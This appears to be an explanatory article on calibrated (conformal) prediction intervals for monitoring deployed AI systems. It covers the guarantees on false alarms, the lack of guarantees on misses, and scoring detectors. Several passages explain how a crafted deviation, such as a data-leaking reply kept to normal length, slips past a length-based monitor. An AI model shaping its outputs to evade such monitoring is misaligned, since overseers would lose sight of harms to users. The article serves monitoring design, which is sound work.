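# Monitoring deployed AI systems with calibrated prediction intervals, and why crafted inputs weaken it

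## What is a calibrated prediction interval, and how does it flag an anomaly?

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a new measurement with a stated probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance that tomorrow's temperature will be between 17 and 23 degrees. If someone calculates the range before the measurement comes in, a value outside it is a reason to look more closely. Operators of AI systems can do this with anything they can measure about a system's inputs or outputs, such as the length of a reply, the time it took, or the number of files an automated assistant opened while producing it.

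Such checks matter because testing before release cannot cover every condition a system will later operate under. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. A program that tested well may still give wrong estimates when the hospital begins to admit much older patients, or when a new microbe is especially severe in children.

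An anomaly is an observation that something other than the normal process produced. Because the definition depends only on the observation's source, a normal process will occasionally produce a strange value that is not an anomaly, and an anomaly may look ordinary. Coverage is the share of normal observations that fall inside their intervals. The alarm level, α (alpha), is the share of normal observations that the operator is willing to see fall outside, each of them a false alarm. An α of 1% corresponds to 99% coverage. An interval is calibrated when someone has used real, normal data to set its width so that coverage matches the promised level.

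Many prediction intervals are not calibrated. A common method has a model predict an average and a standard deviation, then calculates the interval by assuming the data follow a bell curve. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that real data usually do not, so these intervals may be unreliable even with unlimited training data. Conformal prediction, the method they explain, uses the model's past errors to set the interval, without assuming a bell curve.

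### Setting the width by counting errors

The most widely used version is called split conformal prediction, because it splits the available data in two. In an invented example, a company runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. A small separate program reads each customer's request and predicts the length of the reply in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write. The company wants an alarm when a reply has an unusual length, and it will accept false alarms on 1% of normal replies. The steps come from the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024).

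1. Train the predictor on one batch of past requests and replies, all of them normal, and then leave it alone.
2. Take n further normal examples that played no part in the training. They form the calibration set. Give each one a nonconformity score, a number for how unusual it is. Here the score is the prediction error: the gap between the predicted and the actual length, in either direction. The company has 999 examples, and so 999 errors.
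3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number". With n = 999 and α = 1%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The 990th smallest error happens to be 180 tokens.
4. For every new request, lay the interval 180 tokens to either side of the prediction, and raise an alarm if the actual reply falls outside.

Suppose a customer asks how to return a pair of shoes, and the predicted length of the reply is 420 tokens. The interval runs from 240 to 600, which is 180 tokens either side of the prediction. If the assistant gets stuck and repeats itself for 950 tokens, the error is 530 and the alarm goes off. If it instead writes 500 tokens that include another customer's address and order history, the error is 80 and the alarm does not go off. The monitor misses this serious anomaly because it measures only length.

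Sorting the new error together with the 999 calibration errors gives a list of 1,000. If the new reply came from the same normal process, its error is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places. It exceeds the third step's threshold, the 990th smallest calibration error, only if it lands in one of the top ten places, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties between errors can only make alarms rarer.

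The argument assumes only that the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card affects which cards can follow. The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

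The false alarm rate stays at 1% even if the predictor is inaccurate, but the intervals get wider. If the 990th smallest error had been 700 tokens, the interval for the customer with the shoes would have reached up to 1,120 tokens, and the 950-token reply would not have raised an alarm.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there is little calibration data. Without it, the limit would be set so that 1% of the calibration errors lie above it. With 100 examples, that limit is the 99th smallest error. A new normal error can exceed it by landing in either of the top two places out of 101, so the false alarm rate is almost 2%, nearly twice the intended rate. The conformal formula sets the limit at the largest of the 100 errors, which lowers the rate to 1 in 101. With fewer than 99 examples, the formula at α = 1% gives a rank higher than the number of errors. Only an infinitely wide interval can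 then guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1%, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

The calibration data should be separate from the training data. A predictor usually fits the examples it was trained on better than new ones, so errors measured on the training data would be too small and the interval too narrow. An operator whose system is already running does not need to retrain it, however. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes software that calibrates a finished detector on normal data the operator has set aside.

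A fixed margin of 180 tokens ignores how much reply lengths vary between kinds of request. If the predicted reply to a question about opening hours is 40 tokens, the interval extends to 220, so a reply five times the expected length would pass. Long explanations vary more and would probably cause most of the false alarms. One fix is to divide each error by an estimate of the usual error for that kind of request. The third step then gives a multiplier instead of a number of tokens, and the interval is narrow for easy requests and wide for difficult ones. Another fix is to train a model to predict the lower and upper limits directly. Calibration then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount until the coverage is right, and the limits need not be equally far from the expected length. Both fixes change only the score; the sorting and the rank stay the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues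 call the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure.

### The same alarm as a p-value

Much of the writing on anomaly detection never mentions intervals and works with conformal p-values. The conformal p-value of a new observation is the share of all scores, counting its own, that are at least as large as its own:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

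A small p-value means that hardly any normal example was as unusual as this one. Suppose 299 of the company's 999 calibration errors were 80 tokens or more. The leaking reply, with its error of 80, then has a p-value of 300/1,000, or 0.3, which is not unusual. If no calibration error was as large as 530, the 950-token reply, with its error of 530, has a p-value of 1/1,000. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) point out in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* that the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, so no reply could get a lower p-value with this calibration set.

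The rule "raise an alarm if p is at most α" flags exactly the replies that fall outside their intervals. If a reply's error is above 180 tokens, at most nine of the 999 calibration errors can be as large, because the other 990 are 180 or less. So p is at most (1 + 9)/1,000, which is 1%. If the error is 180 or less, at least ten calibration errors are as large, namely the 990th smallest and the nine after it. So p is at least 11/1,000, which is above the 1% alarm level. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the equivalence for any score, alarm level and number of examples.

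The monitor tests the hypothesis that the new observation is exchangeable with the calibration set, and flags an anomaly when it rejects that hypothesis at level α. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the coverage guarantee from the permutation test, a classical procedure that reshuffles the data and counts how often a shuffled order gives a result at least as extreme as the real one. The test is valid whatever statistic it uses, so a conformal monitor can use any score.

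The p-value gives a little more information than the interval. Errors of 185 and 530 tokens both fall outside the interval, but the first might have a p-value of 0.010 and the second 0.001, so an operator with time to look at only one reply would know to open the second. The chance that a reply is normal also depends on how common anomalies are, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that the reply has one chance in a thousand of being normal.

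### Text and images

Length is convenient to monitor because it is already a number. Before calibrating an interval for paragraphs or photographs, someone has to choose a function that turns each one into a number, because an interval needs upper and lower limits.

Angelopoulos and Bates give an example that uses an existing language model to score online comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. They run it on comments known to be harmless, sort the scores, and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff. Only high scores are suspicious, so the interval runs from 0 to the cutoff. On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in several languages, with α at 10%, the system flagged 70% of the toxic comments. It missed a crude French comment mocking someone's speech, and it flagged a harmless Italian complaint that the site was ridiculous for a free encyclopedia. Calibration set the 10%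 limit on false alarms, but the 70% depended on the toxicity model and these particular comments, so it had to be measured on labelled examples.

An anomaly score can come from a model that has never seen an anomaly. Bates and colleagues start from one-class classifiers, which are trained only on clean data and score how well each new item fits that data. An isolation forest cuts the data up at random and counts the cuts needed to separate an item from the rest. Odd items take fewer cuts. For images, a common choice is to have a neural network compress and rebuild the picture, and to use the rebuilding error as the score. The reasoning is that a network trained on normal pictures will rebuild a strange one badly. According to Hennhöfer and colleagues, the raw scores from such detectors are good for ranking items but don't provide a cutoff for flagging them, so calibration is needed to set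 one.

The anomalies a monitor can find therefore depend on the score, and more data will not make up for a poorly chosen one. The customer-service company could rescore its same 999 calibration replies by counting the personal details that belong to anyone other than the customer who is asking. The leaking reply would then stand out, but a rambling 950-token reply that named nobody would not.

### Calibrated probabilities are something else

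"Calibrated" has a second meaning in machine learning. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually assigns a probability to each category. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often each category turns out to be correct. For example, about 20% of the messages given a 20% chance of being spam should be spam. Calibration of an interval concerns how often normal observations fall inside it, and a system can have either kind of calibration without the other.

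One way to build a list of likely answers is to add categories from the most probable downwards until their probabilities total 99%. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), the list will contain the right answer 99% of the time if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated in every respect, but this condition is often too strong to hold. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that neural networks tend to be overconfident in practice, in which case the list contains the right answer less than 99% of the time. Conformal prediction instead uses the network's probabilities to compute scores, then uses fresh data to set a limit on those scores. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the score of an image is one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct category. About 500 fresh images are enough to set the limit, and the list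 for a new image includes every category whose score is within the limit.

A monitor can work even if its scores aren't meaningful probabilities, because the conformal recipe uses only their order. Suppose every toxicity score in the Wikipedia example is replaced by its square root, so that 0.49 becomes 0.7. If the scores were accurate probabilities before, they are now much too high. But their order is the same and the limit moves with them, so exactly the same comments set off the alarm.

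### From ships to AI systems

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction in the second half of the 1990s, and Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues added the split version in 2002. Its use as an alarm came out of maritime surveillance, where Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) applied it to ship movements in *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data*. Two years later, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, they wrote that earlier detectors had many parameters to tune and could have high false alarm rates. Their Conformal Anomaly Detector has one threshold, which is the expected false alarm rate. It compares each new track with all earlier ones, computes a p-value, and raises an alarm if the value is below the threshold. This requires recalculating every score for every new ship,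 so Laxhammar's later book chapter, *Anomaly Detection*, also presents a faster "inductive" version, which is the split method under its older name.

Laxhammar and Falkman hoped to catch dangers at sea including groundings, collisions, smuggling and hijacking. A ship that runs aground by accident is a random fault, since nobody chose its track with a monitor in mind. A smuggler can keep to the usual lane and speed because odd tracks attract attention. An anomaly that someone has shaped to do harm without raising an alarm is a crafted deviation. The 500-token reply with the stranger's address in it could be a random fault caused by a bug, or a crafted deviation by somebody who asked for the record and told the assistant to keep the answer short.

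## What does calibration guarantee about false alarms and misses?

A conformal monitor flags a normal observation with probability at most α if the observation is exchangeable with the calibration set. That is, P(p ≤ α) ≤ α, where p is the observation's conformal p-value. This holds for any number of calibration examples, any data distribution and any predictor, however inaccurate. Calibration sets no such limit on misses, which are anomalies that the monitor fails to flag.

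### Why false alarms stay within the limit

The proof extends the earlier ranking argument from 999 calibration examples to any number n. It assumes the predictor was finished before calibration began, so one fixed rule scores every observation. If there are no ties, the score of a new normal observation is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Ties can only make alarms rarer.

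A score in kth place from the top has a p-value of k/(n + 1). The monitor raises an alarm when this is at most α, which means when k is at most α(n + 1). The number of places that satisfy this is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, so

P(false alarm) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With α at 1%, the customer-service company's 999 examples give a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. With 150 examples, the formula gives 1/151, or about 0.66%, because rounding down leaves part of the allowed 1% unused.

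The proof fails if the scoring rule does not stay fixed. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that several detectors in PyOD, a widely used Python library, do not score new items with a fixed function after training, so conformal p-values computed from their scores are not valid. The rank argument also fails when the same examples are used for training and calibration. Hennhöfer and Preisach studied methods that do this by training many models, each with some examples left out. The larger calibration set allows smaller p-values, but without the rank argument, Hennhöfer and Preisach describe the results as approximations and check them by experiment.

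Exchangeability fails when the traffic changes. If only the mix of requests has changed, and normal replies to each kind of request are the same as before, an operator can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble current requests. According to Hennhöfer and colleagues, this restores the guarantee for a single test if the weights are right, but it cannot help with kinds of request absent from the calibration data. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) reports that when a few examples have most of the weight, the p-values get stuck at their lower bound, and that a randomized version avoids this but gives inconsistent alarms. Other methods adjust the limits over time, as in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026), or widen them to allow for limited tampering.

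### The false alarm rate of one particular monitor

The 1% false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets, but a company has only one. If thousands of companies each collected 999 normal replies from the same source and used them to set a limit, some would happen to collect unusually small errors and set the limit too low. They would get too many false alarms for as long as they used that calibration set, while other companies would set the limit too high.

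If the examples are independent and their errors have no ties, the distribution of false alarm rates across monitors is known exactly. For any normal reply, some share of all normal replies has a larger error. If the reply is picked at random, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A monitor's false alarm rate is the share for its limit, the 990th smallest of 999 errors. Because larger errors have smaller shares, this rate is the tenth smallest of 999 random numbers between 0 and 1, which follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution.

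This distribution has a mean of 1%. About 95% of the companies would have a false alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7%, and about 46% would exceed 1%. With 100,000 normal replies a day, an unlucky company could get 1,700 false alarms instead of the planned 1,000. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread shrinks with the square root of nα, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Low alarm levels therefore need a lot of data. With 1,600 examples, a monitor set to 10% is very unlikely to exceed 12%, but one set to 1% can easily exceed 1.5%.

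Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, saw the same effect in an experiment with handwritten digits. They calibrated a standard conformal method 300 times with a 5% limit on errors. The average error rates roughly met the limit, but the rate exceeded 5% in nearly half of the individual trials.

A company can protect itself by asking for a stronger guarantee, that with 90% probability the calibration set it has collected gives a false alarm rate of at most 1%. If α is fixed in advance, Li and colleagues' method takes one calculation. If the true false alarm rate at some limit were 1%, the number of the 999 calibration errors above that limit would follow a binomial distribution. The chance of five or fewer would be about 7%, and the chance of six or fewer would be about 13%, which is more than the 10% the company accepts. The company therefore allows only five calibration errors above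 the limit, which means setting the limit at the 994th smallest error instead of the 990th. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 0.6%.

An operator who wants to choose the alarm level later, or to combine many p-values, needs a guarantee that covers all levels at once. The calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues provide one by raising the ordinary p-values to allow for an unrepresentative calibration set. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, and the lowest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. At a 1% alarm level, a reply then raises an alarm only if its error would rank among the top four of about 1,000, rather than the top ten. The monitor now misses anomalies ranked fifth to tenth, which reduces its power, the share of anomalies it catches.

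### Checking many replies at once

Even a correct 1% false alarm rate produces many false alarms in heavy traffic. Suppose the company checks 2,000 replies overnight, nearly all normal, and flags the 25 with p-values of 0.01 or less. About 20 normal replies would meet that cutoff by chance, so most of the alarms are probably false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. For a team that has to investigate every alarm, it is the share of investigations they can expect to waste on false alarms.

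The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the false discovery rate the operator will accept. It then flags the k replies with the smallest p-values. A cutoff of t gives at most about mt false alarms, so if it flags k replies, the share that are false alarms is at most about mt/k. The procedure chooses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate within q.

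With 2,000 replies and q at 10%, a cutoff of 0.001 would produce about two false alarms, so the company can use that cutoff if at least 20 replies have p-values at or below it. With 999 calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 0.001. If a single reply leaks a customer's records and the other 1,999 are ordinary, the procedure therefore cannot flag the leak, however extreme its score. Flagging a lone anomaly would require a p-value of 0.00005 or lower, which is possible only with at least 19,999 calibration examples. The procedure works much better when anomalies are common and easy to recognize. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues on space shuttle data, with 1,000 calibration examples and q at 20%, it caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

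The p-values are correlated because they all come from the same calibration set. If the errors in that set happen to be too small, every new reply looks more unusual than it should. Bates and colleagues calculate the correlation between any two normal replies' p-values as 1/(n + 2), or about 0.001 for the company. That is tiny, but its effect adds up over thousands of replies.

Fisher's combination test shows how much damage this can do. The test asks whether a batch contains any anomalies at all. It adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is larger than independent p-values would normally produce. For large samples, Bates and colleagues prove that a test set to a 5% error rate really has an error rate of

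1 − Φ(1.645 / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve and γ is the number of new observations divided by the number of calibration examples. When γ is 3, as with about 3,000 replies and 1,000 calibration examples, the error rate is 20.5%. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets it is 71.7% or more. They also give a corrected version of the test that brings the average error rate back to 5%.

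The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs no correction for the shared calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that sharing the set creates only a kind of positive dependence, under which the procedure is known to work. The false discovery rate stays at or below q, but again only on average over calibration sets. To see what happens with individual sets, they repeatedly split real datasets into training, calibration and test data. Anomalies made up a tenth of each test set, and q was 20%. They scored the items with an isolation forest and applied a variant of the procedure that also estimates how many items are normal.

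| Dataset | Anomalies caught, ordinary p-values | Anomalies caught, conditional p-values | 90th percentile of false discovery rate, ordinary | 90th percentile of false discovery rate, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
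| ALOI | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

With ordinary p-values, the 90th percentile was above the 20% target on four of these five datasets. Conditional p-values lowered it to about the target or below. This barely reduced detections on the shuttle data, where anomalies stand out clearly, but on the digits the monitor lost more than three-quarters of its detections.

### Uneven false alarm rates across traffic

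A monitor can have the right false alarm rate overall but the wrong rate for every group of users. Suppose 90% of the company's normal requests are short factual questions and 10% are complaints, whose reply lengths are much harder to predict. A fixed margin of 180 tokens might flag 0.1% of normal replies to the questions and 9.1% of normal replies to the complaints. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%, which matches the rate set by calibration. But normal replies to customers who complain are flagged 91 times as often as normal replies to the others.

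A company can address this problem by calibrating each group separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each group, so questions and complaints each have a false alarm rate of at most 1%. Conditional p-values do not solve the problem because they protect against an unlucky calibration set but still pool all the company's normal traffic.

The operator has to define the groups beforehand, and each needs at least 99 calibration examples for any alarm to be possible at α = 1%. Splitting the traffic by topic, language and type of customer soon produces groups smaller than that. A 1% guarantee for every individual request is impossible without further assumptions, because the calibration set will usually contain no other request quite like it. Dividing each error by its expected size, as described earlier, often makes the false alarm rates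 more even but doesn't guarantee that they are equal.

### Why the guarantee does not cover misses

The proof doesn't involve anomalies, so it doesn't guarantee how many of them a monitor will catch. For example, a monitor that ignores the reply and uses a random number as its score would be perfectly calibrated. It would flag 1% of normal replies, but it would also miss 99% of anomalies.

A monitor that measures a real property of the output can do just as badly. If replies that leak personal data have the same range of lengths as normal replies, the company's length monitor will catch 1% of them. If a bug produces leaks that are always close to the predicted length, the monitor will catch none of them. Raising α would add false alarms, and it would catch more anomalies only if some of them had fairly high scores.

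The ALOI dataset in the table is a real example, with 283,301 normal items and 1,508 anomalies, each described by 27 features. The average false discovery rate was 2.5%, far below the 20% limit, yet the monitor caught essentially none of the anomalies. An operator who looked only at the false discovery rate would have thought the monitor was working very well.

A better detector can catch more of the anomalies its designers have in mind, but no detector can guarantee a low miss rate for every kind of anomaly. Suppose some anomalies look exactly like normal traffic in everything the monitor can observe. Any rule that flags 1% of the normal traffic must also flag 1% of these anomalies. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves more generally that whether an algorithm can learn to recognize data from outside its training distribution depends on the distributions involved.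 A guarantee about misses therefore has to include an assumption about the anomalies.

### Methods that do limit misses

The most direct approach is to calibrate on anomalies as well. Li and colleagues set one limit using normal examples and another using labelled anomalies, and they use the same counting argument for both. They give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that the miss rate is below a chosen value with a chosen level of confidence.

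To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, an operator needs at least 59 labelled anomalies. Suppose the operator places the limit at the lowest of their 59 scores. The true miss rate can be above 5% only if all 59 come from the highest-scoring 95% of anomalies. The chance of that is at most 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. For a miss rate of at most 1% with the same confidence, the operator needs at least 299 anomalies.

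If the scores of normal items and anomalies overlap a lot, no single cutoff can keep both the miss rate and the false alarm rate below 5%. The monitor can then use two cutoffs, treat the scores between them as undecided, and leave those cases to a human reviewer. If it has to decide every case, the operator must accept higher error rates. Li and colleagues tested this with DevNet, a detector that learns from a few labelled anomalies. On photographs of celebrities, with bald people as the anomalies, the miss rate was 2.6% and the false alarm rate 4.2% when the method used an undecided zone. Without one, the method could guarantee only that both rates were below 15%, and the measured rates were 12.1% and 9.7%. The guaranteed limit without an undecided zone was 25% on census data, with high earners as the anomalies, and 35% on records of a bank's marketing calls, with successful calls as the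 anomalies.

These guarantees assume that future anomalies come from the same distribution as the labelled ones and that the examples are independent. For the customer-service company, 59 recorded cases of an assistant repeating itself would support a guarantee about future repetition of the same kind, but not about leaks of personal data.

Often nobody has labelled any anomalies. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, showed that an operator can do without labels by using two samples, one containing only normal items and one containing an unlabelled mixture of normal items and anomalies. The operator also needs to know the share of anomalies in the mixture, or an upper bound on it. In one of their examples, a program trained on known species has to notice new ones in a survey of freshwater insects. Biologists may have a reasonable idea of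 how many specimens will belong to new species without knowing what those species look like.

The method subtracts the normal items from the mixture. Let π be the share of anomalies in the mixture. For any cutoff, let N be the share of normal items that score below it, M the share of the mixture and A the share of anomalies. Then M = (1 − π)N + πA, and therefore

A = (M − (1 − π)N) / π.

The miss rate is the share of anomalous replies with errors below the cutoff. Suppose 10% of the company's mixed sample is anomalous, and that 99% of the normal replies and 93% of the mixed sample have errors below 180 tokens. With a cutoff of 180 tokens, the miss rate is (0.93 − 0.9 × 0.99) / 0.1, or 39%. The company can lower the cutoff until the miss rate falls to a level it will accept.

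Dividing by π magnifies any sampling error in M and N, so the method needs a lot of data when anomalies are rare. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the company would need about 315,000 examples in each sample to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is at most five percentage points above the estimate. If only 1% of the mixture were anomalous, the company would need about 35 million. The formula is cautious, and in their experiments the method often came close to the target with 10,000 examples or fewer, but it missed more anomalies than intended when samples were small and anomalies were few.

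This method fixes the miss rate, so a weak score leads to more false alarms, rather than to more misses as it does in conformal calibration, which fixes the false alarm rate. In the extended version of the work, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues aimed to catch 95% of the anomalies in six standard datasets. The false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%, depending on the dataset and the share of anomalies.

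Overestimating the share of anomalies is safe for misses, provided that anomalies tend to have higher scores than normal items, but it can cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated the share by at most one percentage point, the false alarm rate rose by as much as 24.6 percentage points. The data alone cannot supply a safe upper bound, because any mixture could, in principle, contain extra anomalies that look just like normal items. The bound has to come from someone who knows the subject.

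Like the method that uses labels, this one assumes that the anomalies come from a fixed distribution. That may be reasonable for insects, which don't try to evade a survey. Liu and colleagues write that a guarantee of this kind makes no sense in adversarial settings, where an opponent can choose new anomalies after the operator has set the cutoff.

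## How is a detector scored against labelled anomalies?

To find out how many anomalies a monitor misses, someone has to run it on observations that people have already labelled as normal or anomalous, and count the mistakes. Suppose the customer-service company handles 100,000 requests a day and 20 of the replies are anomalous. Its monitor has an alarm level of 1% and catches 80% of the anomalies. Every reply then has one of four outcomes:

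- A true positive (TP) is an anomaly that raises an alarm. There are 16 a day.
- A false negative (FN) is an anomaly that raises no alarm, in other words a miss. There are 4.
- A false positive (FP) is a normal reply that raises an alarm. There are about 1,000, which is 1% of 99,980.
- A true negative (TN) is a normal reply that raises no alarm. There are about 98,980.

The usual measures of detection are ratios of these counts:

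- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 1%
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP) = 4/20 = 20%
- Recall, or detection rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 16/20 = 80%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 16/1,016 = 1.6%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.03

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Accuracy, the share of all observations that the monitor classifies correctly, is a poor measure here because a detector that never raises an alarm can have a high accuracy (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023, *Navigating the Metric Maze*). On the company's traffic, such a detector would be right 99.98% of the time.

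### Why most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real, even with a 1% false positive rate and an 80% detection rate, because normal replies outnumber anomalies by about 5,000 to 1. The detector catches 16 anomalies but also flags about 1,000 normal replies. Staff who open every alarm would read about 63 replies for each real anomaly they found.

The same monitor would look excellent on a test set of 1,000 normal replies and 1,000 anomalies. It would raise 10 false alarms and catch 800 anomalies, for a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.88. The false positive and false negative rates are the same in both settings, as long as both contain the same kinds of replies. Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, so an operator has to recalculate them for real traffic.

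Changing α trades one error for the other. The table uses invented detection rates for the company's monitor.

| α | False alarms a day | Anomalies caught, out of 20 | False negative rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 16 | 20% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 19 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01 |

Going from 0.1% to 1% catches six more anomalies but adds 900 false alarms, or 150 for each extra catch. Going from 1% to 5% adds more than 1,300 false alarms for each extra catch. F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, however harmful a miss is. It is highest in the first row, where the monitor misses half the anomalies. That row may be the right choice if a miss means a rambling reply, but the wrong one if it means a leaked medical record.

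For half of its alarms to be real while catching 80% of anomalies, the company's monitor could raise only 16 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of 0.016%. A conformal monitor needs about 6,250 calibration examples before it can raise any alarms at that level. It would also need a score that separates 80% of the anomalies from all but the strangest 0.016% of normal replies.

### What a small set of anomalies can prove

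Normal examples are usually plentiful, but a company may have only a few dozen confirmed anomalies. If it has 50 and the monitor catches them all, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 6%. This is the same calculation that earlier gave 59 anomalies as the minimum for a 5% limit. A monitor that misses 2% of anomalies would still catch all 50 about 36% of the time.

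Results in the middle of the range are even less certain. If the monitor catches 40 of the 50 anomalies, the measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%, so another monitor that catches 43 may be no better.

The company learns less from anomalies that share a cause than from the same number with separate causes. If the 50 replies came from five software bugs, and all the replies from one bug look alike, the company has in effect tested the detector on only five cases. Even if the detector catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such bugs, at the same confidence level.

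Testing many versions of the monitor on the same anomalies makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose ten versions all have a true miss rate of 20%, and their results on the 50 anomalies are independent. The best of them will typically miss only six, so the company would report a miss rate of 12%. It can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on anomalies that weren't used to choose it.

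### Scoring the interval itself

An operator can also score a prediction interval without any anomalies. Coverage should match the promised level, and among intervals with the right coverage, narrower ones are better. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from L to U and an observed value y, it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the nearest limit, if y is outside).

The mean interval score is the average over many observations, and lower scores are better. With α at 1%, the penalty is 200 for every token by which a reply falls outside the interval. The company's interval runs from 240 to 600 tokens, so a 500-token reply scores 360, the width of the interval. A 610-token reply is 10 tokens above the upper limit, so it scores 360 + 200 × 10, or 2,360.

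Because of the factor 2/α, the interval with the best average score leaves out a share α/2 of the values on each side. Suppose the company raises the upper limit by one token. This adds 1 to the score of every reply, because the interval is wider, and subtracts 2/α from the score of each reply above the limit. The two changes cancel on average when a share α/2 of the replies lies above the limit. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

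Neither coverage nor the interval score on normal data measures how many anomalies a detector misses, so detection needs a separate test. If the test data contain anomalies, the interval score can even be misleading, because an interval wide enough to include them avoids the penalty for values outside it.

### A worked example from 2021

*Multivariate Anomaly Detection based on Prediction Intervals Constructed using Deep Learning* (Mathonsi and van Zyl, 2021) is an early study of whether better prediction intervals make better anomaly detectors. It compares six forecasting methods, three statistical and three based on neural networks, on five time-series datasets.

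One technique for getting intervals from a neural network randomly switched off 15% of its units, made a forecast, and repeated this 100,000 times. The interval limits were percentiles of those forecasts. A second technique added randomly chosen past errors to the fitted values, refitted the model, and forecast again, also 100,000 times. Neither technique has the separate calibration step of conformal prediction, and coverage was poor. The table gives the range of coverage across the six methods for intervals that should have covered 99%.

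| Dataset | Source of the anomalies | Actual coverage of the 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution in Beijing | Added at random | 93.05% to 98.24% |
| One household's electricity use | Added at random | 91.44% to 98.95% |
| Bicycle rentals in Washington | Added at random | 91.65% to 97.72% |
| Vibration of bearings run until they failed | Unclear | 90.71% to 94.91% |
| Visits to Yahoo websites | Labels supplied with the data | 89.71% to 94.94% |

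None of the 30 combinations reached 99% coverage. Anomalies explain only part of the shortfall, since they made up between 1.3% and 2.1% of each dataset. On the Yahoo data, even the best method left 5% of the observations outside its intervals, although anomalies made up less than 2% of all observations. On the bicycle data, the intervals from an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, covered 95.19% of observations at the 95% level but only 94.22% at the 99% level. This is odd because an interval with wider percentiles should never cover less.

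An observation outside its interval did not automatically raise an alarm. Mathonsi and van Zyl added two further conditions:

1. The observation's interval score had to be at least 33% larger than that of an earlier observation outside the limits.
2. The observation had to lie beyond ten standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/k² of values are more than k standard deviations from the mean, which is 1% for k = 10.

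These conditions reduce false alarms, but α no longer sets the false alarm rate. Chebyshev's inequality holds for almost any distribution, so its limit is much wider than necessary for most data. If the company's replies averaged 420 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, only replies longer than 1,020 tokens could raise an alarm, and the detector would miss the 950-token runaway reply.

The first condition can also make the detector miss repeated faults. The published pseudocode compares each observation with the last one the detector flagged, so each new alarm needs an interval score at least a third higher than the previous alarm's. Ten equal faults in a row could therefore produce only one alarm, and a tenth alarm would need a score at least 13 times that of the first.

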